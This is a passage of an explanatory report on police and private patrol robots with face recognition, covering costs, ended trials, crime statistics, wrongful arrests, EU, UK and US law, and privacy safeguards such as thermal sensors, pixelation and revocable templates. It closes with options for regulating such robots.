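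Two public bodies have tested cheaper robot dogs from Unitree, whose robots have had serious security flaws. Nottinghamshire Police in Britain tried a Go2, according to IEEE Spectrum, and Taipei's city government tested a Unitree dog for pavement inspections in 2025. Neither trial seems to have included face recognition.

### What police pay, and what cheaper robots would change

| Robot | Face recognition | Price |
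|---|---|---|
| Dubai's DPR2 | Yes, according to the police | Not published |
| Hangzhou's traffic robots | Not mentioned | Not published |
| Wenzhou's robotic ball | Reported, not confirmed | $41,000–$55,000 to make |
| K5 in Huntington Park | Possible, use unconfirmed | $8,000 a month |
| K5 in the New York subway | Ruled out by the mayor | $12,250 for the trial |
| Spot, planned by ICE | Not stated | About $75,000, or $120,000 with an arm |
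| Unitree Go2, basic version | Not mentioned in the police trial | From about $1,600 |

Wilkins (2026) gives the price with an arm in *After Putting in a Massive Order for Electric Shock Gloves*. In NBC News' *A RoboCop, a park and a fight* (2019), Huntington Park's police chief put the cost of the robot at $60,000 to $70,000 a year, about the same as a basic officer's salary. But the invoices that MuckRock obtained come to $96,000 a year.

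New York reportedly paid $9 an hour for the robot, a rate Adams called "below minimum wage". At that rate, $12,250 pays for about 57 days around the clock, but the robot was supposed to patrol only from midnight to 6 a.m. If the city paid for whole days, each hour of patrol cost about $36, not counting the officer who had to accompany the robot.

ICE's upper budget of $2 million would buy about 26 Spots without arms, 1,250 basic Go2s, or about 17,000 home-built robots at $117 each. No agency could use that many, because somebody has to steer the robots and check their alerts. But a police force that today has to choose a single site could afford to leave one of the cheaper robots in every park or housing estate.

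Police might also buy cheap robots without public debate. Huntington Park's police asked the mayor and council to approve a $240,000 budget, but many departments could buy a $1,600 robot without a vote. The US FCC's import decision would limit such purchases only for new foreign-made models.

### Trials that ended

Proof News, a nonprofit newsroom, looked for security robots used in the US since 2015 by businesses as well as public bodies. In an August 2026 article published with 404 Media, it reported at least 21 deployments, of which at least 13 had ended. Some of those were trials with a fixed end date, so a deployment that ended did not necessarily fail. Proof News also relied partly on news stories, which may cover cancelled robots more often than those that stay in service.

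The reasons for dropping the robots varied. San Antonio's airport turned down a lease after a month in which its robot struggled to navigate and responded poorly to door alarms. Salem, Oregon, said it had no more money for the three robots in its parking garage. A police sergeant there said complaints about the garage had dropped sharply since the robots left, but he did not know whether this was due to new traffic-calming measures or a lingering effect of the patrols.

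Dublin, Ohio, ended its trial of a K5 on 12 May 2026, after less than ten months. The robot identified no crimes and led to no tickets or arrests (Vugrincic, 2026, *DubBot robot 'retires' from Dublin police after less than a year*). The city had paid $128,080 to use two robots for a year, one in a parking garage and one in a park, but the park robot never went into service. Dublin expects $60,532 back, which would bring the cost to $67,548, or about $232 for each day the garage robot was on duty.

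The lack of arrests does not by itself show that the robot failed, because a robot that deterred every thief would also have led to no arrests. Dublin collected no other performance figures, according to Fox News. To test for deterrence, the city could have counted thefts in the garage before and during the trial, and in a similar garage without a robot. Even a fall in thefts might have had another cause, because the city has also added gate arms and mirrors to the garage since the trial began, according to the City of Dublin's *Public Safety Technology*.

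### Did the robot in Huntington Park reduce crime?

Huntington Park's police produced the best-known figures in favour of patrol robots. They compared seven months when a K5 was in Salt Lake Park to the same months a year earlier. Knightscope's *What Happened in Huntington Park?* (2020) reproduces the analysis the police gave the city council.

| Police activity in the park | June–December 2018, no robot | June–December 2019, with robot | Change |
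|---|---|---|---|
| All recorded entries | 277 | 249 | −10% |
| Crime or incident reports | 48 | 26 | −46% |
| Arrests | 11 | 14 | +27% |
| Citations | 120 | 38 | −68% |

The police concluded that the robot was having a positive effect, but the comparison cannot show this, because crime might have fallen in 2019 without the robot. It may have fallen across the whole city. The city leased the robot after residents complained about safety, so the earlier year may have been unusually bad, and such years are often followed by better ones whatever the police do. Building work had also closed part of the robot's route, according to NBC News, and may have kept some visitors away.

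A control area, meaning a similar park without a robot, would have helped to separate these causes. Suppose crime reports in that park had fallen from 50 to 30, or 40%. The same trend would have reduced reports in Salt Lake Park from 48 to about 29 without any robot. The robot could then have accounted for a drop of only about three reports, or 10% instead of 46%.

The rise in arrests is too small to mean much. If arrests occur at random at a steady rate of 12 or 13 every seven months, two seven-month periods will differ by three or more arrests over half the time. Chance is a less likely explanation for the fall in crime reports, so something probably changed in the park. The fall in citations may reflect a change in policing more than in visitors' behavior, since officers who spend less time in a park write fewer citations.

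The first row is also hard to interpret. The police describe it as a 10% fall in calls for service, but the entries include work officers started themselves. If reports, arrests and citations do not overlap, the entries outside those three categories rose from 98 to 171, and the analysis includes no explanation for the rise.

It is unclear how the robot could have led to more arrests. The police told the council that the robot was operating "at full capacity", but months after the launch the chief told NBC News that only Knightscope could watch the live video. The emergency button also connected to the company. When a fight broke out, a woman pressed the button repeatedly, and the robot told her to step out of the way. The police had asked for footage only after people vandalised the robot itself.

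The robot may still have deterred crime by being visible. The best evidence on this comes from fixed cameras. In 2019 the criminologist Eric Piza and three colleagues combined dozens of studies that compared places with and without CCTV. Crime fell by about 13% in places with cameras relative to those without, with the largest effect in car parks and no significant effect on violent crime. A robot might deter more crime than a fixed camera because people notice it more, or less because it can be in only one place at a time.

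### What the makers say in their favour

Knightscope's Stacy Stephens told NBC News that people who don't know what a robot can do may decide to "go somewhere else". That is plausible, but thieves may then steal elsewhere. The deterrence also depends on the public not knowing what the robot does, and Huntington Park had no signs explaining its robot. The chief said he would put them up once all its features worked.

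Makers also say robots save labour. A property manager in Shenzhen told Shenzhen Government Online that a robot dog costing over 300,000 yuan had cut human night patrols by four hours. In New York, by contrast, the robot created work for the officer who escorted it. 404 Media reports that Knightscope has since bought a security guard company and plans to combine robots with human guards.

The case for sending robots into danger is much stronger. Boston Dynamics lists uses such as detecting gas, examining suspicious packages and checking buildings after a fire. The NYPD's policy (2026) describes using robots, including its Spot, in incidents involving hostages, barricaded suspects or hazardous materials. In *GT on the spot*, Zhao (2026) reports seeing a remote-controlled robot find and retrieve an explosive device from rubble at a Chinese police equipment fair.

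If a bomb destroys a robot, the police have to replace a machine, but no officer is killed. Cheaper robots would let small forces that cannot afford a Spot send a machine in first. But none of these jobs requires face recognition or daily patrols of a park.

### Identifying protesters

There seems to be no documented case of a police robot identifying a protester, but police have identified protesters with other cameras. In August 2019 Nikolay Glukhin travelled on the Moscow underground with a life-size cardboard figure of a jailed activist. Police found pictures of his protest online and arrested him in the underground a week later. A court fined him for failing to give notice of the demonstration. In 2023 the European Court of Human Rights ruled that Russia had violated his rights to privacy and free expression. It accepted that the police had probably used face recognition to identify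 and find him.

In the US, ICE recently spent nearly $4 million on face recognition from Clearview AI, whose search engine uses photos the company collected online. According to 404 Media's *ICE Spends Millions on Clearview AI Facial Recognition*, one stated purpose is to investigate people the agency believes have assaulted its officers. The same search can also identify bystanders and peaceful protesters who appear in photos of a clash.

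A robot could make this easier by driving along the edge of a crowd and filming faces that a camera on a building would miss. It would be conspicuous, and some people might stay away from a protest because they saw one there, even if it was only filming.

### Patrols in poor and minority neighbourhoods

The New York police returned a leased Spot in 2021 after a public outcry. Congresswoman Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez had complained that the police were testing "surveillance ground drones" on "low-income communities of color". Two years later the department brought Spot back for use in dangerous situations. The Next Web reports that police in Honolulu used a Spot to interact with homeless people.

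These cases do not show that police send robots to poor areas more often than to rich ones. The evidence of unequal placement is better for fixed cameras. In 2022 Amnesty International mapped New York's public cameras and found that areas of the Bronx, Brooklyn and Queens with a higher share of non-white residents had more cameras that police could use for face recognition.

A robot can reinforce uneven patrolling. Suppose two neighbourhoods have the same number of offences, and a robot spends four days in one for every day in the other. It will record about four times as many offences in the first. If the police use those records to plan the next patrols, they will keep sending it there.

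Police can reply that they patrol where people report crime, and that residents of those areas deserve protection. A snack bar worker in Salt Lake Park told NBC News that he felt safer walking to his car with the robot around. This is a fair argument for a patrol, but a weaker one for checking every passer-by's face against a watchlist, because most of the false alerts would be about those same residents.

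### Wrongful arrests after a false match

In January 2020 Detroit police arrested Robert Williams outside his home, in front of his wife and two young daughters, and held him for about 30 hours. Software had matched a blurred still of a watch thief, taken from a shop's security camera, to an old driving licence photo of Williams. A security contractor then picked him out of a set of photos. She had seen only the video, not the theft itself, so her choice was not independent evidence.

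Detroit settled his lawsuit in 2024 for $300,000. Its police may no longer arrest someone based solely on a face recognition result, or on a photo line-up that came directly from one. Popular Science reported early that year that false matches had led to at least seven wrongful arrests in the US, nearly all of them of Black people. There have been more since, including that of Trevis Williams, whom New York police arrested in April 2025 although he was about eight inches taller than the man the victim had described.

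These cases can't be used to calculate an error rate, because they are only the ones that became public and nobody knows how many searches police ran in total. They show that officers sometimes trust a match even when other evidence contradicts it. WYSO (2025) reports that Cleveland police and prosecutors got into trouble for using Clearview in a murder case, although the company's guidelines say its results should not be used as evidence in court.

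None of the known wrongful arrests began with a robot. A small patrol robot would often take the same kind of poor picture as the shop camera in Detroit, and it could send an officer to the person within minutes, before anyone had checked an alibi. Guariglia (2021) warns in *Police Robots Are Not a Selfie Opportunity, They’re a Privacy Disaster* that even an unarmed robot can endanger someone's life by calling the police on them.

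Having an officer review each case helps catch obvious mistakes, but it helps less with lookalikes. In 2018 a traffic camera in Ningbo, China, detected the face of Dong Mingzhu, a well-known businesswoman, in an advertisement on a passing bus. The system displayed her picture on a public screen as a jaywalker, an error an officer would have spotted at once.

### Robots bought for one purpose and used for another

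The best-known example with a robot is from Dallas, where police in 2016 attached an explosive to a remote-controlled robot and used it to kill a gunman who had shot dead five officers. Many people thought this was justified, but police forces buy such robots mainly to protect people from bombs. San Francisco later approved a policy that would have let police kill suspects with robots, then reversed it after protests.

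Face recognition has spread in the same way. ICE officers have an app that can identify a person when they point a phone camera at the person's face. It uses a system that normally checks travellers entering and leaving the US. In May 2026 the agency requested $7.5 million to develop its own identification technology, according to *DHS wants to build AI smart glasses using the facial recognition tech* (Gioino, 2026). If ICE buys Spots to inspect dangerous places, it could run their video through its existing software without changing the robots.

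Boston Dynamics forbids customers to arm its robots. Patrick Eddington of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, told FedScoop that the company could not stop an abuse while it was happening. The people affected would have to rely on the operator's restraint or go to court afterwards.

Individual officers can misuse a system too. The Next Web reports that US police officers have faced charges for using number plate cameras to search for people they knew. A log of faces would reveal more, because it would also cover journeys on foot.

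### The EU's limits on live face recognition

The EU's AI Act prohibits police from using live face recognition in public places, with exceptions. The prohibition has applied since 2 February 2025 and covers robots as well as fixed cameras. Police may use the technology only where it is strictly necessary for one of these purposes:

- searching for particular victims of abduction, human trafficking or sexual exploitation, or for missing people;
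- preventing a specific and imminent threat to life or physical safety, or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack;
- finding a suspect in one of the serious crimes on the Act's list, such as murder, rape or armed robbery, if the maximum sentence is at least four years.

Even then, a country must first pass its own law allowing such use. The police need approval from a court or an independent authority, with limits on the time, the place and the people they are looking for. In an emergency they can start without approval but must request it within 24 hours. If they don't get it, they must stop and delete the results. They must also assess the effect on people's rights, and they may not base a decision that harms someone only on the software's output.

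A robot like Dubai's, which looks for wanted people on every patrol, would rarely meet these conditions. Shoplifting is not on the list, and a permanent patrol does not fit easily with an approval limited to a certain time and place. The police could still use a robot to look for a kidnapped child in the streets around a station for one evening.

The EU's AI Act has looser rules for searching recorded video than live video, so a face search that would be illegal on a police robot's live video could be legal on its recordings. The Act classes searches of recordings as high-risk instead of prohibiting them. Police generally need approval within 48 hours, but not for the first attempt to identify a suspect from evidence of a crime. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until as late as December 2027.

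In 2025, Hungary banned Pride marches and allowed police to use face recognition to identify people who attended. Critics argued that this broke the Act. Attending a banned march is not on the Act's list of serious crimes, so whether Hungary broke it depends partly on whether the searches are fast enough to count as live. The Act does not cover national security, and its ban on live face recognition does not apply to private companies, which have to follow the GDPR instead.

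### Britain expands its use

British police use live face recognition much more freely. Officers usually park a van with cameras in a busy street and compare everyone who passes with a watchlist. In June 2026 London's Metropolitan Police announced that it would use live face recognition more widely, according to Digital Journal's *London police to extend use of live facial recognition, drones* (2026). Its commissioner argued that policing would fail if it could not keep up with criminals' use of technology.

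Britain had no statute specifically about live face recognition when the government began consulting on one in December 2025. Police relied on their general powers, on data protection and human rights law, and on their own policies. In 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled that South Wales Police had used the technology unlawfully, partly because its policies left officers too much discretion over where to use it and whom to put on the watchlist.

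The London figures are the best evidence that live face recognition can work for police. In the year to September 2025, the cameras scanned about 3.1 million faces and produced 2,077 alerts. The police counted ten of the alerts as false and made 962 arrests. That is about one false alert per 310,000 faces. The hypothetical watchlist robot would produce 59 false alerts among 2,000 passers-by, or about one per 34 faces.

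These figures come from the police themselves and don't show how many of the 962 people officers would have caught anyway. Eight of the ten false alerts involved Black people, though ten cases are too few for a reliable comparison between groups. The vans have good cameras, a leading algorithm and officers standing nearby to check each match. A cheap robot with free software has none of these advantages, so London's results do not show that such a robot would work.

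### American cities and their bans

The US has no federal law specifically limiting police face recognition, so the rules depend on the state and city. San Francisco banned its police and other city departments from using the technology in 2019, and Boston followed in 2020. Unlike the EU's ban, these generally cover searches of recorded video as well as live video. Portland, Oregon, also prohibits private businesses from using face recognition in places open to the public, so the ban would cover a shop's patrol robot.

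New York instead requires its police to publish a policy on each surveillance technology they use. The Legal Aid Society's *Statement in Response to Reporting that the NYPD Subway Robot* (2024) accuses the police of not fully meeting this requirement for the subway robot. Disclosure helps residents argue against a robot, but does not stop the police from using it.

City bans do not bind federal agencies, so ICE could use a robot dog with face recognition in Boston even though the city's police could not.

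Police can also get around a local rule by relying on somebody else's cameras. New Orleans allowed its police to use face recognition only to look for suspects in certain serious crimes, not for general surveillance. The Washington Post reported in 2025 that a private network of more than 200 cameras had been scanning the city's streets for wanted people and sending alerts to officers' phones. The police chief had paused the alerts shortly before the story appeared. A landlord's patrol robot could send the same kind of alert without the police having to own a robot.

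## Which safeguards reduce the risks, and what do they leave?

The most effective safeguard is to leave face recognition out. Many security jobs only require a robot to detect a person, and a robot without a gallery of known faces can't mistake a passer-by for a wanted person or log an employee's movements by name. If an owner needs recognition, other measures can limit what data the robot keeps and who sees it, but nearly all of them depend on the owner's cooperation.

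### Detecting people without naming them

An object detector draws a box around a person and labels it "person" without computing a template. Tyagi and Gaur's drone does this on a Raspberry Pi 4 in about 520 milliseconds a frame, with the processor drawing under 3 watts. Newer models are faster. Ultralytics' Korean quick-start guide, *빠른 시작 가이드*, lists 67 milliseconds an image for a small 2026 model on a Pi 5, excluding the time to prepare the image and process the result. Converting the model from the common PyTorch format, in which it takes 299 milliseconds, makes it more than four times as fast. Biswas's *Characterizing Face Recognition for Resource Efficient Deployment on Edge* notes that the amount of arithmetic a model needs is often a poor guide to its speed, so builders should time a model on their own board.

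A robot that only detects people can't tell an employee from an intruder, so it works best in a building that should be empty. It still films faces, and its owner can run face recognition on the saved video later.

### Sensors that record less of the face

A builder can prevent that later search by using a sensor that never captures a clear face. The survey *Face De-Identification* (2026) describes lenses that distort light before it reaches the sensor, and cameras with too few pixels for recognition. Thermal arrays, which measure heat on a coarse grid, are a cheap option. The fall-detection system in *TaFall* (2026) uses an 80-by-62 array that costs $10, whereas an entry-level 320-by-240 thermal camera costs about $500. *A computer vision-based model for occupancy detection using low-resolution thermal images* (Cui, Zakka and Lee, 2025) adapts a standard object detector to find people in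 coarse thermal images.

*PepDeTech* (2026) collects results from earlier work on monitoring rooms and doorways:

| Sensor | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 8-by-8 thermal array with a motion sensor | Counting people in a room | Typical error of 0.35 people |
| Thermal array | Counting people through a doorway | 93% correct |
| 8-by-8 depth sensors | Counting people crossing between zones | About 0.4% error |
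| Radar | Tracking one person | 98% correct |
| Radar | Tracking five people | 65% correct |

A robot would probably do worse, because its own movement changes the background. Thermal sensors also depend on distance and room temperature.

The privacy protection is also weaker on a robot that can move closer to people. If the $10 array covered a 60-degree view, a face two metres away would be between five and six pixels wide. At half a metre it would be 22 pixels wide, more than an ordinary 640-pixel camera captures at five metres. Heat images are harder to match with photos, but sharp ones still show the face. The software in *Lightweight Facial Landmark Detection in Thermal Images via Multi-Level Cross-Modal Knowledge Transfer* (2025) locates facial features in them on a small embedded computer.

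Depth data can also identify people. *Face in the Beam* (2026) linked faces in car lidar scans to photographs more often than chance would allow. In *ICPR 2026 Competition on Privacy-Preserving Person Re-Identification from Top-View RGB-Depth Camera (TVRID)* (2026), teams tried to re-identify 86 people from overhead camera images. Depth images made the task harder, but the best methods still did well. The organisers conclude that privacy depends on who the attacker is and what other data they have. A depth sensor therefore protects a passer-by better from casual viewing than from somebody who already has reference images to compare.

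### Keeping the work on the robot

On-device processing keeps faces away from a maker's servers and staff. It used to require a weak model, but that is changing. In *Controlled Evaluation of Hybrid Multi-Face Recognition Pipelines for Real-Time Occluded Face Recognition*, Abdullahu, Kadriu and Piangerelli (2026) ran a ResNet-100 model, the large type in the earlier compression comparison, on an 8GB Pi 4. It processed 4.6 frames a second with a delay of 273 milliseconds, which is fast enough for somebody walking past. A laptop with a graphics processor handled 29 frames a second with a delay of 34 milliseconds.

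In live tests with partly covered faces, accuracy was about 97.5% with five people in view. The team's own data covered only 15 people from a limited personal circle, so it can't show how the system performs on the general public. The system also doesn't check that a face is live, so a printed photo might fool it.

Local processing does not restrain the owner, and a thief who takes the robot also takes the data. Immediately discarding each non-matching template reduces what the thief gets, but the pictures have to be discarded too. The robot in *Development of Surveillance Robot Based on Face Recognition* photographs everyone it senses, so deleting only the template would leave the photos and any recording of the video stream.

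### Blurring faces

Blurring faces lets a guard see what happened in a video without seeing who was there. Shaju and colleagues' system blurs faces for ordinary users but shows administrators the original. The desktop program that plays the video does the blurring after the clips have left the camera, so the clear recordings still exist. The robot would have to blur each frame before saving it to protect people from a thief or a curious administrator.

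Shaju and colleagues use Gaussian blur, which replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours, and prefer it to pixelation because it looks more natural. Blur is less secure, however, because its averages overlap and so retain much of the original information. Pixelation replaces a whole block with one average, so many different originals give the same result. For example, a block with values 10 and 30 and a block with values 15 and 25 both become 20.

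In *Privacy Blur* (2025), a study at Meta, Mahloujifar, Kokhlikyan and colleagues started with a blurred picture, searched for an image that would look like it once blurred, and then checked whether software could read that image.

| Method | Licence plates, before and after the attack | House numbers, before and after the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Light blur | 35% → 88% | 57% → 84% |
| Heavy blur | 26% → 60% | 30% → 55% |
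| Pixelation, 4 by 4 blocks | 25% → 25% | 26% → 26% |
| Pixelation, one block | 22% → 22% | 20% → 20% |

The percentages are the share of characters or digits the software read correctly. The team tested digits and plates rather than faces because identifying real people from blurred faces would have raised ethical problems. The figures for faces could differ. The attacker knew the exact blurring program and its settings, which is realistic for a hobby robot with published code.

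Pixelation can fail as well. The team trained software on labelled examples of pixelated house numbers, and it read 55% of digits hidden by 4-by-4 blocks. A solid black box leaves nothing to recover, provided the face detector finds the face. If the detector misses a face in 5% of frames, the face stays visible in about 15 frames of a ten-second clip at 30 frames a second, and one clear frame may be enough to identify the person.

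Covering every face in the footage with a black box also hides the faces of intruders. Some methods instead replace each face with a different one and let someone with a secret key restore the original. According to *Secure and reversible face anonymization with diffusion models* (2025), one earlier method of this kind cut the share of faces that a recognition model could match from 99% to 0.6%. This protects people only from those without the key, so their privacy depends on who holds it.

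### Templates that an owner can cancel

Software can rebuild a face from a stolen template, and defences built into the face model don't always prevent it. *Model Inversion meets Cryptographic Fuzzy Extractors* (2025) reports that attackers could still re-identify at least 30% of users of some defended models.

Revocable templates work a little like passwords. PolyProtect, one such method, takes five numbers *v* from a template at a time and combines them using that person's own secret coefficients *c* and exponents *e*:

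*p* = *c*₁*v*₁^*e*₁ + *c*₂*v*₂^*e*₂ + … + *c*₅*v*₅^*e*₅

The system stores only the results of a calculation on the face template. The calculation raises each number in the template to an exponent, multiplies it by a coefficient, and adds the products. The coefficients and exponents are the person's keys. Each result combines five numbers, but this example uses two for simplicity. If a template begins 0.5, 0.2, coefficients of 4 and −10 and exponents of 2 and 1 give 4 × 0.5² − 10 × 0.2 = −1. After a theft, the owner enrols the person again with new keys. Coefficients of 20 and 5 and exponents of 1 and 2 give 20 × 0.5 + 5 × 0.2² = 10.2, so the stolen value no longer matches.

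Cancelling a stolen face template doesn't stop the thief from rebuilding the face. Krivokuća Hahn, Maceiras and Marcel (2026), in *A Deeper Dive into the Irreversibility of PolyProtect*, found that when the keys were random, an attacker who had them could recover a usable template in 69% to 100% of cases. When the system instead attacked each new template itself and kept changing the keys until the attack failed, the attacker's success rate fell to between 0% and 4.4%.

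The recommended settings also cause more false non-matches. With one of the two models, the rate rose from 0.3% to 0.9% on phone videos and from 1.1% to 5.8% on infrared images taken in a car. If 40 employees each met a robot five times a day, the infrared increase would raise false intruder reports from about two a day to about twelve.

Homomorphic encryption lets a computer compare face templates without decrypting them. *CipherFace* (2025) took about 38 milliseconds per comparison, so checking one face against 40 employees would take about 1.5 seconds. Specialised methods are much faster. *IDFace* (2025) searched a million encrypted templates in 126 milliseconds, about twice the time of an unprotected search. *Lightweight, Practical Encrypted Face Recognition with GPU Support* (2026) is meant for weak devices and searches up to 32,768 entries in under a second, but a server with a graphics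 processor does most of the computation.

Somebody still has to hold the decryption key. Krivokuća Hahn and colleagues rejected this kind of encryption for distributing humanitarian aid, partly because they couldn't guarantee the key's safety in the field. The same objection applies to a key stored on a robot that a thief can carry away.

### Rules for the people who run the robot

A written statement of the robot's purpose is easy to produce and helps settle later arguments. "Security" is too vague, but "Tell the guards if anyone is in the warehouse between 8 p.m. and 6 a.m." rules out timing employees' breaks and makes it clear that the robot doesn't need names. The owner can still rewrite the purpose, so staff or tenants should have a say in any change.

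The owner should then test the robot on the people it will meet. *A LoRa-Based Multi-Node System for Laboratory Safety Monitoring and Intelligent Early-Warning* reports a useful first test, in which the system correctly identified ten laboratory members in 952 of 1,000 frames, with 100 frames from each member. This test included only members, so it could not confirm the team's conclusion that the threshold separated members from non-members.

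A better test would include many strangers. If the robot mistook 1% of strangers for staff, a test with 300 of them would have a 95% chance of catching at least one error. Testing five groups that thoroughly would take 1,500 volunteers, which is realistic for a manufacturer but hardly for a hobbyist. The owner should also decide in advance which result would end the trial. A city needs performance figures during a trial, but Dublin, Ohio, did without further figures because its pilot was meant to test the robot before any expansion, according to Fox News' *Cyber expert says 'Robo-Cops' are a reality that 'could' happen*.

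The guards who check alerts need testing too. An owner can occasionally send them an alert with a match known to be wrong. If they confirm it, the check isn't working.

An access log is useful only if the people it records can't edit it. Shaju and colleagues' program recognises administrators by a list of email addresses in a local file. Anyone who can change that file could probably make themselves an administrator, so the list and the log should be kept on a separate computer.

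An impact assessment, written before the robot starts work, describes what the robot will collect, why a less intrusive method won't do, who could be harmed and what the owner will do about it. The GDPR requires one for large-scale, systematic monitoring of public places, and the owner must consult the regulator if the risk is still high after those measures. The weakness is that owners assess their own projects and may have already bought the robot.

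People also need a way to complain. A label on the robot with its ID number and a phone number is cheap, but somebody has to answer the phone and have the authority to correct a record or stop the robot. People who never learn that the robot misidentified them won't know to complain.

### The Hertfordshire patrol robot

An owner could also ask people what they want before building a robot. *Creating Trustworthy Patrol Robot with an Ethical Design Approach* (Shidujaman and Samani, 2024) describes a low-cost police robot for developing countries. Shidujaman and Samani based its design on an earlier survey of "different stakeholders", aiming to maximise trust and deal with risks such as navigation failures.

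The project's abstract doesn't say who the stakeholders were, how many there were, whether their answers changed any feature, or whether people trusted the finished robot more. It does state that the robot would use face recognition to identify criminals, the feature most likely to worry the people it films. The procedure is promising, but the abstract gives no evidence that it worked.

Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,194 Chinese police officers about humanoid police robots. Officers can judge whether a robot would help them, but they can't speak for the people it would watch. Marcu, Lin and colleagues note in *Would I Feel More Secure With a Robot?* that it is unclear how far affected communities have taken part in designing security robots.

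A more convincing study would survey residents or employees as well as guards, publish the changes they requested, and survey the same people again after a few weeks with the robot. It would also let them say they don't want the robot. Higher trust alone would be a poor goal, because people might trust a robot that hides its face recognition.

### Redesigning the factory robot

The factory robot's job is to tell guards about people who shouldn't be there. Suppose the factory closes at night, except for five employees on a night shift. The robot could do most of that job without a gallery:

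1. It patrols only at night, with a shutter over the camera. The motion sensor and a $10 thermal array look for people.
2. When it finds somebody, it asks them to hold a badge to its reader. The badge proves that the person may be there but carries no name.
3. If the badge is valid, the robot moves on and records nothing.
4. If no valid badge appears within ten seconds, the shutter opens and the robot takes three photos. It encrypts them with a key that only the control room can undo, sends them there and deletes its own copy.
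5. The control room deletes the photos after three days unless there has been an incident, and logs everyone who opens them.

The original design would take 200 photographs a day if each of 40 employees met the robot five times. In the redesign, five employees who each meet the robot four times a night produce 20 encounters. If they fail to show a badge 5% of the time, the robot photographs one encounter a night, and the control room holds pictures from about three encounters at any time.

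During the ten-second wait, an intruder walking at 1.4 metres a second could get 14 metres away before the shutter opens. The robot could instead take photos immediately and delete them when it sees a valid badge, but then it would go back to photographing every employee. The wait seems acceptable for a warehouse with ordinary stock, but probably not for one that stores explosives.

Several risks remain:

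- An intruder can use a stolen badge or cover their face.
- The thermal array can miss somebody behind shelves or next to a hot machine.
- A hacker who takes over the robot can open the shutter.
- A guard can photograph the control room's screen with a phone.
- The owner can put face recognition back.

During the day, when everybody is moving around, the robot's badge check would be a nuisance, and a badge reader at the entrance would work better.

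### Where control is possible

No technical measure removes the last of those risks. The parts are general-purpose, the software is free, and an owner who can build the robot can delete the code that blurs faces or erases photos. Control has to come from someone other than the owner, and each possible point of control limits different kinds of misuse.

| Point of control | What it could stop | How an owner gets around it |
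|---|---|---|
| App stores | Ready-made apps that identify strangers | Installs a program from elsewhere |
| Face search services | Putting names to strangers with no prior photo | Builds a private watchlist |
| Model licences | Open use by companies that fear lawsuits | Ignores the licence at home |
| Robot makers | Misuse of millions of ready-made machines | Builds a robot |
| Owners | Any misuse, once somebody can prove it | Stays anonymous |
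| Places of use | Robots in shops, schools, flats and parks | Uses the robot at home |

Face search services look like the best place to stop strangers from being identified, because a hobbyist can copy a face model but can't easily copy an index of a billion pictures. A service could refuse searches for anyone except the user, though it would need a reliable way to check that the face is the user's. This restriction wouldn't help a woman whose former partner already has plenty of photos of her.

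For home-built robots, the most important safeguards are those that apply to the owner or the place. A law such as BIPA applies whatever parts the owner used. A rule requiring robots in public to carry a visible registration number would help victims find the owner, but it would also mean some paperwork for harmless hobbyists. Shops and landlords can turn away a camera robot without knowing what software it runs.

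### A ban or regulated use?

A ban on face recognition in mobile robots would have to define "robot". Scholars quoted in *Regulating Police Robots* (2023) argue that "there is no good legal definition of a robot", and the paper's working definition also covers drones, surgical systems and self-driving cars. A weight limit like the one in the FCC's import decision would exclude toy-sized machines. A ban on recognition software that runs on the robot itself would not cover a robot that sends its video to a desktop computer. A law would do better to prohibit identifying people in pictures from a moving machine, wherever the software runs.

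The best argument for a ban is that bystanders can't consent and can't see what a robot's software does. Inspectors enforcing detailed rules would have to examine each robot's code, which an update could change the next day. A ban is simpler for makers, shops and landlords to follow. It would also have little effect on many security jobs, which can be done with detection and badges.

Supporters of regulated use can point to good uses that a ban would end, such as a home robot that recognises family members or a police search for a kidnapped child. They can also cite London's police face recognition vans, which have produced few known false alerts. A ban covering only robots would also push some owners towards fixed cameras and phones. *Global Perspectives on Addressing Police Misconduct with Robocops* proposes rules based on responsible use, accountability and openness.

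That argument works for the police and large companies, which have records to inspect and money to lose, but it is weak for the thousands of private owners whom nobody will audit. A sensible compromise would ban private owners from using robots to identify people in places open to the public, unless each person has opted in before the scan. Police could apply for a limited search, with the kind of court approval the EU requires. Inside homes, recognition could stay legal if it runs on the robot and discards guests' faces.

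Such a law would not physically stop an abuser from running a home-built robot in his own house. It would give his partner grounds for a complaint, but she would first have to know what the robot does and be safe enough to report it.
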